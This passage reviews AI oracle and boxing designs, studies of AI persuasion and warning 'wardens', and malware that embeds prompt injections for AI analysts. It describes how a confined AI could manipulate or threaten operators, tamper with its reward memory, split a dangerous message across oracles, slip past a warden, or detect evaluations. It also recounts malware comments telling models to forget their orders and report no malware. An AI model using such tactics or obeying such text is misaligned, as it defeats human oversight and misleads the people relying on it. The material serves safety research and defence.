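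Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried both approaches in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of the things it could say would eventually get it released. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would say something that got it released.

### The counterfactual oracle

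The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose someone asks it what a company's share price will be in three months. Once the oracle has answered, chance decides what happens next:

- Usually, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic judge stores the answer, waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

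*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compares this to a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode, the reward is always zero, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating the reader. In reward mode, there is no reader to manipulate.

The judge uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really expect. If F is the price and o is the oracle's answer, one such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Its expected value is

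−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

where E[F] is the expected price and Var(F), the variance, measures how unpredictable the price is. If the answer can't affect the price, the oracle controls only the second term, which is best when o = E[F].

The oracle's actual reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure times E[S(F, o) | erasure]. The oracle can't change that probability, so its best answer is o = E[F | erasure], the price to expect if nobody reads the answer. Erasures can be rare, because making them rarer shrinks the expected reward for every answer in proportion and leaves the best answer the same.

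### Forecasts that change the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, each company makes a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If investors and customers read it, the company makes 0.7 times that fixed profit plus 0.6 times the forecast.

One company makes a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast. If people read a forecast of p, its profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, or 4.2 + 0.6p.

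| Published forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A published profit forecast p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5. An oracle rewarded on its published forecasts would therefore forecast 10.5, and the profit would be 75 percent higher than if it had published nothing. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. In the experiment, the network learned only from the erased cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because publication raised each profit to 1.3 times the forecast.

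A self-confirming forecast can do harm, even though one that predicts higher profits may sound harmless. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the oracle then gets the top score for accuracy.

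A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. Most research on these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect what they predict, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) and showed that the forecast with the best expected score is then generally not honest.

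For example, suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank's collapse makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that remains true after publication is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces that collapse is certain, the true probability becomes 0.8 and the expected squared error is only 0.2. Announcing that collapse is impossible lowers the true probability to 0.2 and gives the same error. Both announcements are false, but they score better than the honest forecast because they make the outcome more predictable. The forecaster can also choose between them, and so decide whether the bank will probably survive.

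Better scoring rules can help with yes or no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one if the forecast's influence is limited, but they proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) presents a simple class of rules that avoids rewarding manipulation in the paper's model of yes or no forecasts. The counterfactual oracle can use an ordinary scoring rule because it is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads.

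### Answers about an unread world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle's answers describe "the wrong world", since anyone reading an answer knows that somebody has read it. An investor who reads the forecast of 6 would probably rather know that the profit will actually be 7.8.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, which is often the right prediction for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. An oracle whose predictions had to stay true after publication might leave out any danger that people would avert once warned.

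Heitzig is more concerned about an oracle's freedom to choose between answers than about its influence. Suppose a startup's founder asks how likely the company is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. A forecast of 10 percent might come true by discouraging everyone, and a forecast of 80 or 90 percent by attracting money and effort. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is deciding the company's future. Heitzig would have it report a set of values that a fixed rule determines completely. Under fairly mild assumptions, the simplest version is the range from the outcome without a forecast to the self-confirming value that people would reach by repeatedly publishing and correcting forecasts. For the company in the table, that range is 6 to 10.5.

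### The low-bandwidth oracle

People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, but the oracle can choose only from a list they have checked in advance. In the strictest version, the list contains just "yes" and "no". The oracle might still get more reward by escaping, but none of the allowed answers would let it escape. Designers who want longer answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for making that estimate.

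The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer. For example, it might predict which of N companies' shares will do best over the next week. If its choice ranks r-th, its reward is (N − r)/(N − 1). With 11 companies, the reward is 1 for the best choice, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

This oracle can also make its own predictions come true because people act on the answer, for instance when it names a share and investors then rush to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

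The oracle's reward for each answer must also depend only on that answer. Otherwise, the oracle could give up some accuracy now to build a dangerous message from answers that are harmless individually.

Using several oracles creates the same risk. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. If one combination would persuade the reader to release them both, each oracle could supply its half.

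Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the two oracles only if people can check the first half of the answer and settle its reward before running the second oracle. The first oracle then has no motive to start a dangerous message for the second to finish, because it would gain nothing by doing so. But the reader still receives all 10 bits, twice what the designers were confident was safe, so the oracles still have the means to send such a message.

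### The boxed myopic agent

The boxed myopic agent can say far more, because its safety depends on when its words can affect the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room by any known route.

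Each session in the room is an episode. Cohen and colleagues call the AI myopic because it chooses its words only to maximize its reward for the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. Anything the operator does outside happens too late to affect the AI's reward, so the AI would gain nothing by talking its way out the way players did in Yudkowsky's game.

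The AI still has a strong incentive to influence the operator inside the room. The operator is there so that the AI can work on tasks no program can score, such as proposing a research plan. Cohen and colleagues say that the operator's presence is not a safety measure.

The AI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The mentor does this more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less.

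However, the setup is safe only if the AI understands how its rewards work. The rewards the operator enters are stored as numbers in computer memory, and the AI might suspect that its real reward is the stored number, not the one the operator entered. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the AI's past experience equally well, so experience alone can't rule out the dangerous one.

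Cohen and colleagues favor the safe theory by penalizing theories for the memory they need to predict events during an episode. They multiply a theory's starting probability by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each extra unit of memory. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten extra units starts out 1,024 times less likely. Predicting only what happens in the room doesn't require tracking the outside world until the door opens. If a theory says outside events affect the current reward, using it requires tracking those events too, which should take more memory.

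### What the safety proof assumes

The proof that the AI will stop seeking influence outside the room depends on several assumptions:

- The theories the AI considers include a correct one. To be sure of this, it would have to consider an enormous number of theories, some of which simulate the whole world, so nobody could actually run it. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable".
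- Every sufficiently accurate theory that links the current reward to the AI's effects on the outside world needs more memory than the correct theory.
- The room really is sealed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is weak. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the paper, compares the neural networks that people had used for ten simulated control tasks. Tasks that took more numbers to describe generally needed wider networks. But two versions of a walking task, each described by 24 numbers, needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so the difficulty of the task also mattered. The comparison also doesn't test whether adding an outside world to a particular room would require more memory. Cohen and colleagues present it only as a first sign that researchers can test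 the assumption.

The word "asymptotically" in the 2019 paper's title marks a major limitation. The theorem shows that after some finite number of episodes, the AI's leading theory will always be a safe one, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero, but it doesn't give the number of episodes. A harsher penalty might also lengthen the wait, because it lowers the initial probability of accurate theories that need a lot of memory. Until then, the AI might act on a false theory and try to influence the outside world, and a single success could cause serious harm.

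Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the AI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans. They admit that this is "hand-waving", but note that no other algorithm for general intelligence had even their limited guarantee.

### Convincing answers and threats

Even after the AI has learned the right theory, its reward depends on convincing the operator. An accurate answer earns more than a false one only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues consider deception in the room a manageable problem because people can learn from failures and try again. For example, operators who discovered a flaw in one proposal could ask, in a later episode, for the best argument against the next one. This works if people discover mistakes before they do serious damage. An operator who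 leaves with a faulty drug design could still harm people by using it, although the AI would gain nothing from that harm.

Cohen and colleagues are more worried about threats. The AI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. They argue that the AI could act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. That is a good answer if the operator recognizes the threat, but the AI might also lead the operator to cause harm unknowingly.

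One variant of the design is meant to reward the AI for useful information instead of convincing answers. The operator talks to the AI and then estimates the probability of an event. The AI scores well if the estimate proves accurate. Cohen and colleagues would still keep this version in the sealed room, because otherwise the AI could improve its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

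### Checking the answers

The automatic judge of a counterfactual oracle can score only answers that someone can eventually check. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test it even when an erasure hides the oracle's answer, because otherwise the judge has no result to compare with that answer.

A low-bandwidth oracle can handle some vaguer questions because people see its answers. For example, it might recommend one research project from a list. The project's results alone wouldn't show how good that choice was, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. People may judge the difference subjectively, but they base that judgment on the projects' results instead of the oracle's arguments.

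Other questions take too long to settle, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of how best to keep the climate healthy for the next 100 years. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces the user earns the reward. Debate avoids the wait but rewards persuasion directly, so the user has to rely on each system to expose the other's false arguments. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding the debate in their sealed room and making both systems lose if the door opens early, so that neither gains from influencing the outside world.

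The judge may also be vulnerable. During an erasure, only the judge reads the oracle's answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the judge. An answer could exploit a flaw in the judge's software to get the highest score. This would be code execution rather than persuasion, so ordinary software security would help. Accepting only a single number in a fixed format would also help, because it gives the oracle much less room for an attack than free text.

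### Asking a second oracle

When an oracle's answer is erased, people may be tempted to ask another oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer changes. For the company that makes 6 without a forecast, the second oracle would forecast 6, people would read that, and the profit would be 7.8. The first oracle would therefore forecast about 7.8. If a third oracle were available to replace the second, the first would forecast about 8.9, and with a longer chain its answer would approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

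Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to never repeat a question after an erasure. One laboratory can easily follow this rule, but it is much harder to enforce if many organizations run their own oracles and ask them about the same share prices.

Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle never actually erases an answer. The oracle plans its answers using a model of the world in which people see only a blank screen. Since people never see a blank screen in reality, the oracle can't learn how they respond to one by observing them. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received answers to unrelated questions. The problem of the second oracle remains, since the people in the model might also respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

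### Giving a trained system the intended motive

The arguments for these designs depend on the AI pursuing the reward its designers chose. A modern AI system usually receives rewards only during training. Everitt and colleagues expect the finished system to keep behaving as if it were maximizing its training reward. But training might also produce a system that earned good rewards for other reasons.

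*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that language models might acquire goals their developers never chose. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training often rewards them for answers that people like, and so for their effect on the reader. A question-answering system built from such a model might have learned to influence people before anyone gave it a counterfactual reward.

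The counterfactual oracle also depends on erasures being unpredictable. If it could tell that an erasure was not coming, every answer would earn zero, so the reward would give it no reason to prefer an accurate answer to a manipulative one. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior. A system might notice differences between real use and the cases in which it earned rewards, even if it couldn't predict a properly random draw.

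LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio and colleagues work with, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. Its central part estimates probabilities, and its developers aim to keep it from forming preferences about the world. They start with a randomly initialized network, which is very unlikely to have coherent goals, and never let the effects of its predictions influence its training. They also rewrite the training data to show who said what. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person made the claim, so the system doesn't need to adopt the writer's beliefs or aims.

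The Scientist AI also uses a question similar to the counterfactual oracle's. Its trainers ask how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, and repeat this for different answers (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026, *The Scientist AI*). In the company example, the system would predict a profit of 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and a profit of 10.5 after a forecast of 10.5. A fixed rule, perhaps like Heitzig's, can then choose which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the system judges these hypothetical cases accurately.

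Bengio and colleagues have proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among random networks, and the training doesn't directly favor them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also depends on rewriting the training data correctly, and the paper gives requirements for this step but not a complete method. The argument is promising, but LawZero is still building the system, so its safety in practice is uncertain.

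### Artifacts with fixed motives

Reward designs work only for people who can train the AI. The author of a malware sample, a forged document or a message from space chose its purpose before the analyst received it, and the analyst can't change that purpose with a reward. The new owner of an AI system that someone else trained has a similar problem. They could train it further, but would have difficulty confirming that its old motives were gone.

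Output limits hold whether a document's author is friendly or hostile, but an analyst still has to read the document and choose an answer from the list. Suppose the analyst tells a decision-maker only which of eight categories a suspicious document belongs to. If the document misleads the analyst, the decision-maker gets the wrong category but never sees the argument behind it, while the analyst remains exposed to that argument. Some working systems restrict answers this way when a language model reads hostile text. If the analyst is an AI, its developers can design its rewards, even though they can't control the author's.

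Combined answers are a bigger problem with a found artifact than with oracles. Two oracles have to coordinate to send a dangerous message in halves, and settling the first one's reward early removes its motive to take part. A document has a single author, who may have planned for several readers. If twenty analysts each report 5 bits about it to the same person, one author may have shaped up to 100 bits of what that person receives. Checking each report before requesting the next doesn't change the author's motive, so the limit has to apply to the total information about the artifact that leaves quarantine.

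## Experiments on protecting human readers from persuasion

An output limit can keep an artifact's arguments away from a decision-maker, but somebody still has to read them. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested several precautions that might protect that reader, including shorter messages, warnings from a second AI, feedback and training. The participants were mostly members of the public, students and hospital employees, so the results apply only indirectly to professional analysts.

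### AI against skilled human persuaders

How much protection a reader needs depends on how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the effect on each group's agreement compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

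| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them also practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching raised their average effect by one point, which could have been chance.

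The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

A change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI may have made good arguments. But participants were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

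When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is only mildly reassuring for a quarantine, because an analyst who writes a report the same week will probably send it long before the effect fades.

### Shorter and slower replies

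The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to about 92 seconds per reply and told them to write about 51 words. Those replies averaged 55 words.

Shortening the AI's replies by about 80 percent was in effect a test of a loose output limit. It reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or only about 30 percent, which left the AI tied with coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points.

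The researchers think the limit worked mainly by reducing the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims usually changed more minds. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI with only about five claims per conversation, an estimate based on the reported increase after coaching.

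Under the limit, participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100, as did their ratings of the strength of the arguments. An analyst using the same limit would lose some of the information they want from an AI.

A quarantine would need a stricter rule than this one. The models often didn't keep to the target length, so the researchers adjusted the instructions each day to control the average, but individual messages could still be much longer. Software could enforce a maximum. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Perhaps a long document that the reader must take slowly would be less persuasive than the same text in a fast chat, but the experiment didn't test this.

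Even in the shortened conversations, the AI could write about 350 words, in about six replies of 55 words each. This is far more than a low-bandwidth oracle can communicate, since it can only pick an answer from a list.

### Answers without arguments

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a one-bit limit. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. An AI assistant then gave them advice on five of the questions, and they could change their answers.

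Some students discussed each question with the assistant for up to five minutes. Others saw only the answer it recommended, in a single line without reasons. For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. Half of the groups saw the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

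| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, the assistant got students to switch answers 42 percent of the time in conversation and 17 percent of the time with a single line. The researchers estimated that about 3 percent of students would have switched by chance. Removing the arguments made students much less likely to switch, but some still gave up an answer they were sure of because the assistant named the other one.

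Limiting the assistant to a single line also made it harder for students to recognize good advice. On the first four questions, when students got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversation persuaded them 81 percent of the time if the assistant was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. A single line persuaded them 25 percent of the time if the assistant was right and 32 percent if it was wrong. The limit therefore reduced the assistant's success at misleading students by a third and its success at correcting them by more than two-thirds. The students apparently needed to hear the arguments to tell a true answer from a false one.

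A serious difficulty with quarantines that pass on only a category or a yes or no is that the reader, though less likely to fall for a bad argument, can judge the answer only by its source. It would help if someone else could check the answer independently before anyone acted on it.

### What feedback changes

When an assistant was always wrong, students who had received feedback showing the correct answers followed it 21 percent of the time after a conversation, compared with 48 percent for students who had not. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the assistant's influence.

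Feedback helped less when people were unsure of their own answer. In two smaller experiments, Jones and colleagues chose the last question from those the student had been least confident about. An assistant that had already given four wrong answers then persuaded 61 percent of students who had received feedback and 89 percent of those who had not. About 40 percent would have switched by chance. The students with feedback knew that the assistant was unreliable, rating it 2.5 out of 7 on average, but many followed it anyway.

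Analysts often examine an artifact because they don't know what it does or who made it, and they may never find out whether their conclusions were right. A laboratory can give them some feedback by mixing cases with known answers into their work, much as Sunde and Dror recommended for forensic examiners.

But feedback can also help a deceiver who builds trust first. When students could see that the assistant had answered the first four questions correctly, 67 percent accepted its false answer to the fifth, compared with 38 percent when they had no feedback. A hostile author could exploit this by being accurate about everything the analyst can check and lying only about the point that matters.

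The students were also poor at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. Those who had seen the assistant fail every time gave almost the same rating to two explanations, that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In a quarantine, an analyst who mistakes deception for carelessness may keep reading the source.

An earlier experiment suggests that people can sometimes use what they already know to learn to distrust an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Each person's partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them, argued for the wrong answer about half the time. On those questions, people chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent of the time with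 a human partner.

Claude's success at misleading people fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each quiz question, while its success when arguing for the right answer hardly changed. Participants who stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it later agreed with it 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Participants with human partners showed no similar drop.

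It's unclear why these participants adjusted when the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not. Their quiz was longer, they were paid for accuracy, and the AI was an older model. In both cases, people could catch a falsehood only if they already knew something about the subject.

### Wardens

A warden is a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the human about manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one in their 120-person experiment on AI advisers with hidden goals. Each participant made four decisions, two with honest advisers and two with dishonest ones. A dishonest adviser might, for example, push the weaker job candidate.

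After each message from an adviser, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a note of two or three sentences. It couldn't block or rewrite anything. In one case, a coding assistant asked for access to the participant's whole home directory, and the warden pointed out that a website project didn't need it.

The warden cut the dishonest advisers' success rate from 65.4 percent to 30.4 percent. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment decision, 39 for file access, 38 for a business pitch and 19 for hiring, though the fall for hiring was not statistically significant.

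Honest advisers also lost 8.6 points, because the warden sometimes treated good advice as manipulation. In the hiring task, it tended to mistake ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's fear of the worst outcome and cast suspicion on advisers who correctly aimed for the highest expected return. The harm was less clear for file access, since people who refused an honest request usually offered a reasonable alternative, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed.

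Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. A warden prevents about 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with dishonest advisers and causes about 9 per 100 with honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm when at least 20 percent of advisers are dishonest. If falling for manipulation is ten times as harmful, 2.4 percent is enough. People quarantine material they already suspect, so a warden should usually be worth having there.

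Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations in which a language model took the human's place. These covered 14 situations, including one in which a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. The warden reduced the dishonest advisers' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but it also reduced the honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 points.

| Warden in the simulations | Dishonest adviser's success |
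|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (no more capable than the model it protects) | 13.5% |
| Intermediate | 12.8% |
| Strong (as capable as the adviser) | 10.8% |

The result for weak wardens is encouraging because it means people might be able to use an older, better understood model to watch a newer one. The human experiment also supports this, since its warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a person.

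In the simulations, dishonest advisers succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden's warnings gave reasons for concern than when they only announced a risk. Telling the simulated user to look out for pressure, flattery and unsupported claims worked about as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. It's unclear how much of the benefit to human participants came from the warden's advice and how much from its presence, which may have put them on their guard.

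The biggest gap is that Wachowiak and colleagues report no test in which an adviser knew about the warden or tried to deceive it. The advisers' published instructions don't mention a warden, and the warden sent its notes only to the user, so the advisers had no reason to counter it.

The measured protection is probably close to a best case, because a real attacker who expected a warden could try to get around it. The warden reads everything the adviser writes, so the adviser could include a prompt injection telling the warden to stay silent. The adviser could also manipulate the user too gradually to trigger a warning, or mention early on that security tools often raise false alarms.

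### Phishing training

Another approach is to train the reader. The best large-scale evidence comes from phishing, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzed a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

The organization sent every employee a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise if they were in a training group, or an ordinary error message if they were in the control group.

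On average, the training reduced the share of people who clicked by only 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31 percent did on one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. The organization also required general security training every year, but people who had completed it recently did no better than those who had done so long ago.

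The effect was small partly because most employees ignored the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who completed an interactive session later had 19 percent lower odds of clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful already, but employees who finished a page of written advice showed no such improvement, so the exercise itself may have helped.

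These employees were busy with other work and had no particular reason to suspect any one email. An analyst who opens a file in quarantine already expects deception, and a laboratory can require analysts to finish their training. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that training analysts is useless, though it is a good reason not to rely on a short course without measuring its results.

Feedback succeeded in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where the students dealt with the same assistant every time. In the trial, employees in the training groups who clicked learned at once that they had been fooled, but this barely helped them with the next email, which used a different story. Feedback may be better at exposing one unreliable source than at teaching people to recognize manipulation in general. If so, it would help someone who questions the same AI for months more than someone who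 reads files from a different author every day.

### Experts, high stakes and stronger persuaders

Expertise may protect readers less than one would hope. Jones and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions about it correctly but were no better at resisting the assistant. Students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. However, only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about people who have worked in a field for years.

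Professional analysts also have better ways to check a claim than the quiz takers and students, who were not supposed to look anything up and had only a few minutes for each question. Kaspersky's analysts, for example, could rebuild part of Olympic Destroyer and compare the result with the forged header. An experiment on analysts would need to allow this kind of work, because it may protect them more than any ability to sense manipulation. Expertise alone is not enough, as the effect of background information on forensic examiners shows.

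The stakes were low in all the persuasion experiments. A participant could lose a £1 bonus or a small payment for a correct answer, whereas an analyst's mistake might lead a government to blame the wrong country for an attack. People might think more carefully with so much at risk, but paying for accuracy did not fully protect participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz. People given false arguments by Claude answered 55.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for people working alone.

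No participant in these experiments dealt with the same persuader for weeks. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants took part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or even add to it. Someone who works with one AI for a year could learn its weaknesses, as the quiz takers began to do, or could come to rely on it without checking.

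The AI persuaders were also weaker than some that analysts may face. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their main experiments in May 2026, and companies have released more capable models since then. The researchers instructed the models to persuade but didn't report training them specifically for it. A model that had practiced on thousands of people, or against a copy of the warden, might do much better.

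Skilled persuaders may also depend less on the truth. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33 percent when they argued for a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, readers will find it harder to judge whether a conclusion is true from the quality of the argument as AI systems become more persuasive.

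## Malware written to mislead AI analysts

Malware analysts now use language models for some of the reading they used to do themselves, and some malware authors have started adding text meant for the models. Most known attempts are crude, but in controlled tests a believable false explanation misled one model far more often than a direct order did.

### How a language model reads a sample

Security teams often use language models for triage, the first sorting of suspect files by how much attention they need. A compiled program is usually too large to give to a model whole, so other tools extract the parts most likely to be useful. These include readable text, the names of the system functions the program uses, and the date it was compiled. The model reads the extracts and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and a short explanation. A person or another program then decides whether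 the file needs a closer look, such as a run in a sandbox.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model operates a reverse-engineering tool and sometimes has permission to run commands on a computer. Malware that misleads such a model could cause code execution as well as a wrong report.

The sample's text reaches the model in the same input as the operator's question, which makes prompt injection possible. Operators can put markers around the sample's text, but the markers are also text, and a malware author who guesses their format can imitate them.

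It takes an attacker almost no effort to add a message meant to mislead an AI analyst. Computers skip the comments in a script when they run it, so a message in a comment does not change what the malware does.

### Direct instructions in 2025

According to Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, the earliest example is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, its author told AI systems that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, although it contains no code to do so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

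In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained an instruction for AI models to forget their previous orders and report that they had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. *AI Evasion* reports that Check Point's own AI analysis system also flagged the file as malicious and noted the attempted prompt injection.

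Check Point Research could only guess why the author included the instruction. The program printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment or a joke.

### Supply-chain payloads

Later malware authors tried to stop the analysis instead of dictating its result. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions two such cases, both supply-chain attacks, which spread malware through software that programmers install and build into their own products. The leaked code of one, Shai-Hulud, contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, from analyzing it.

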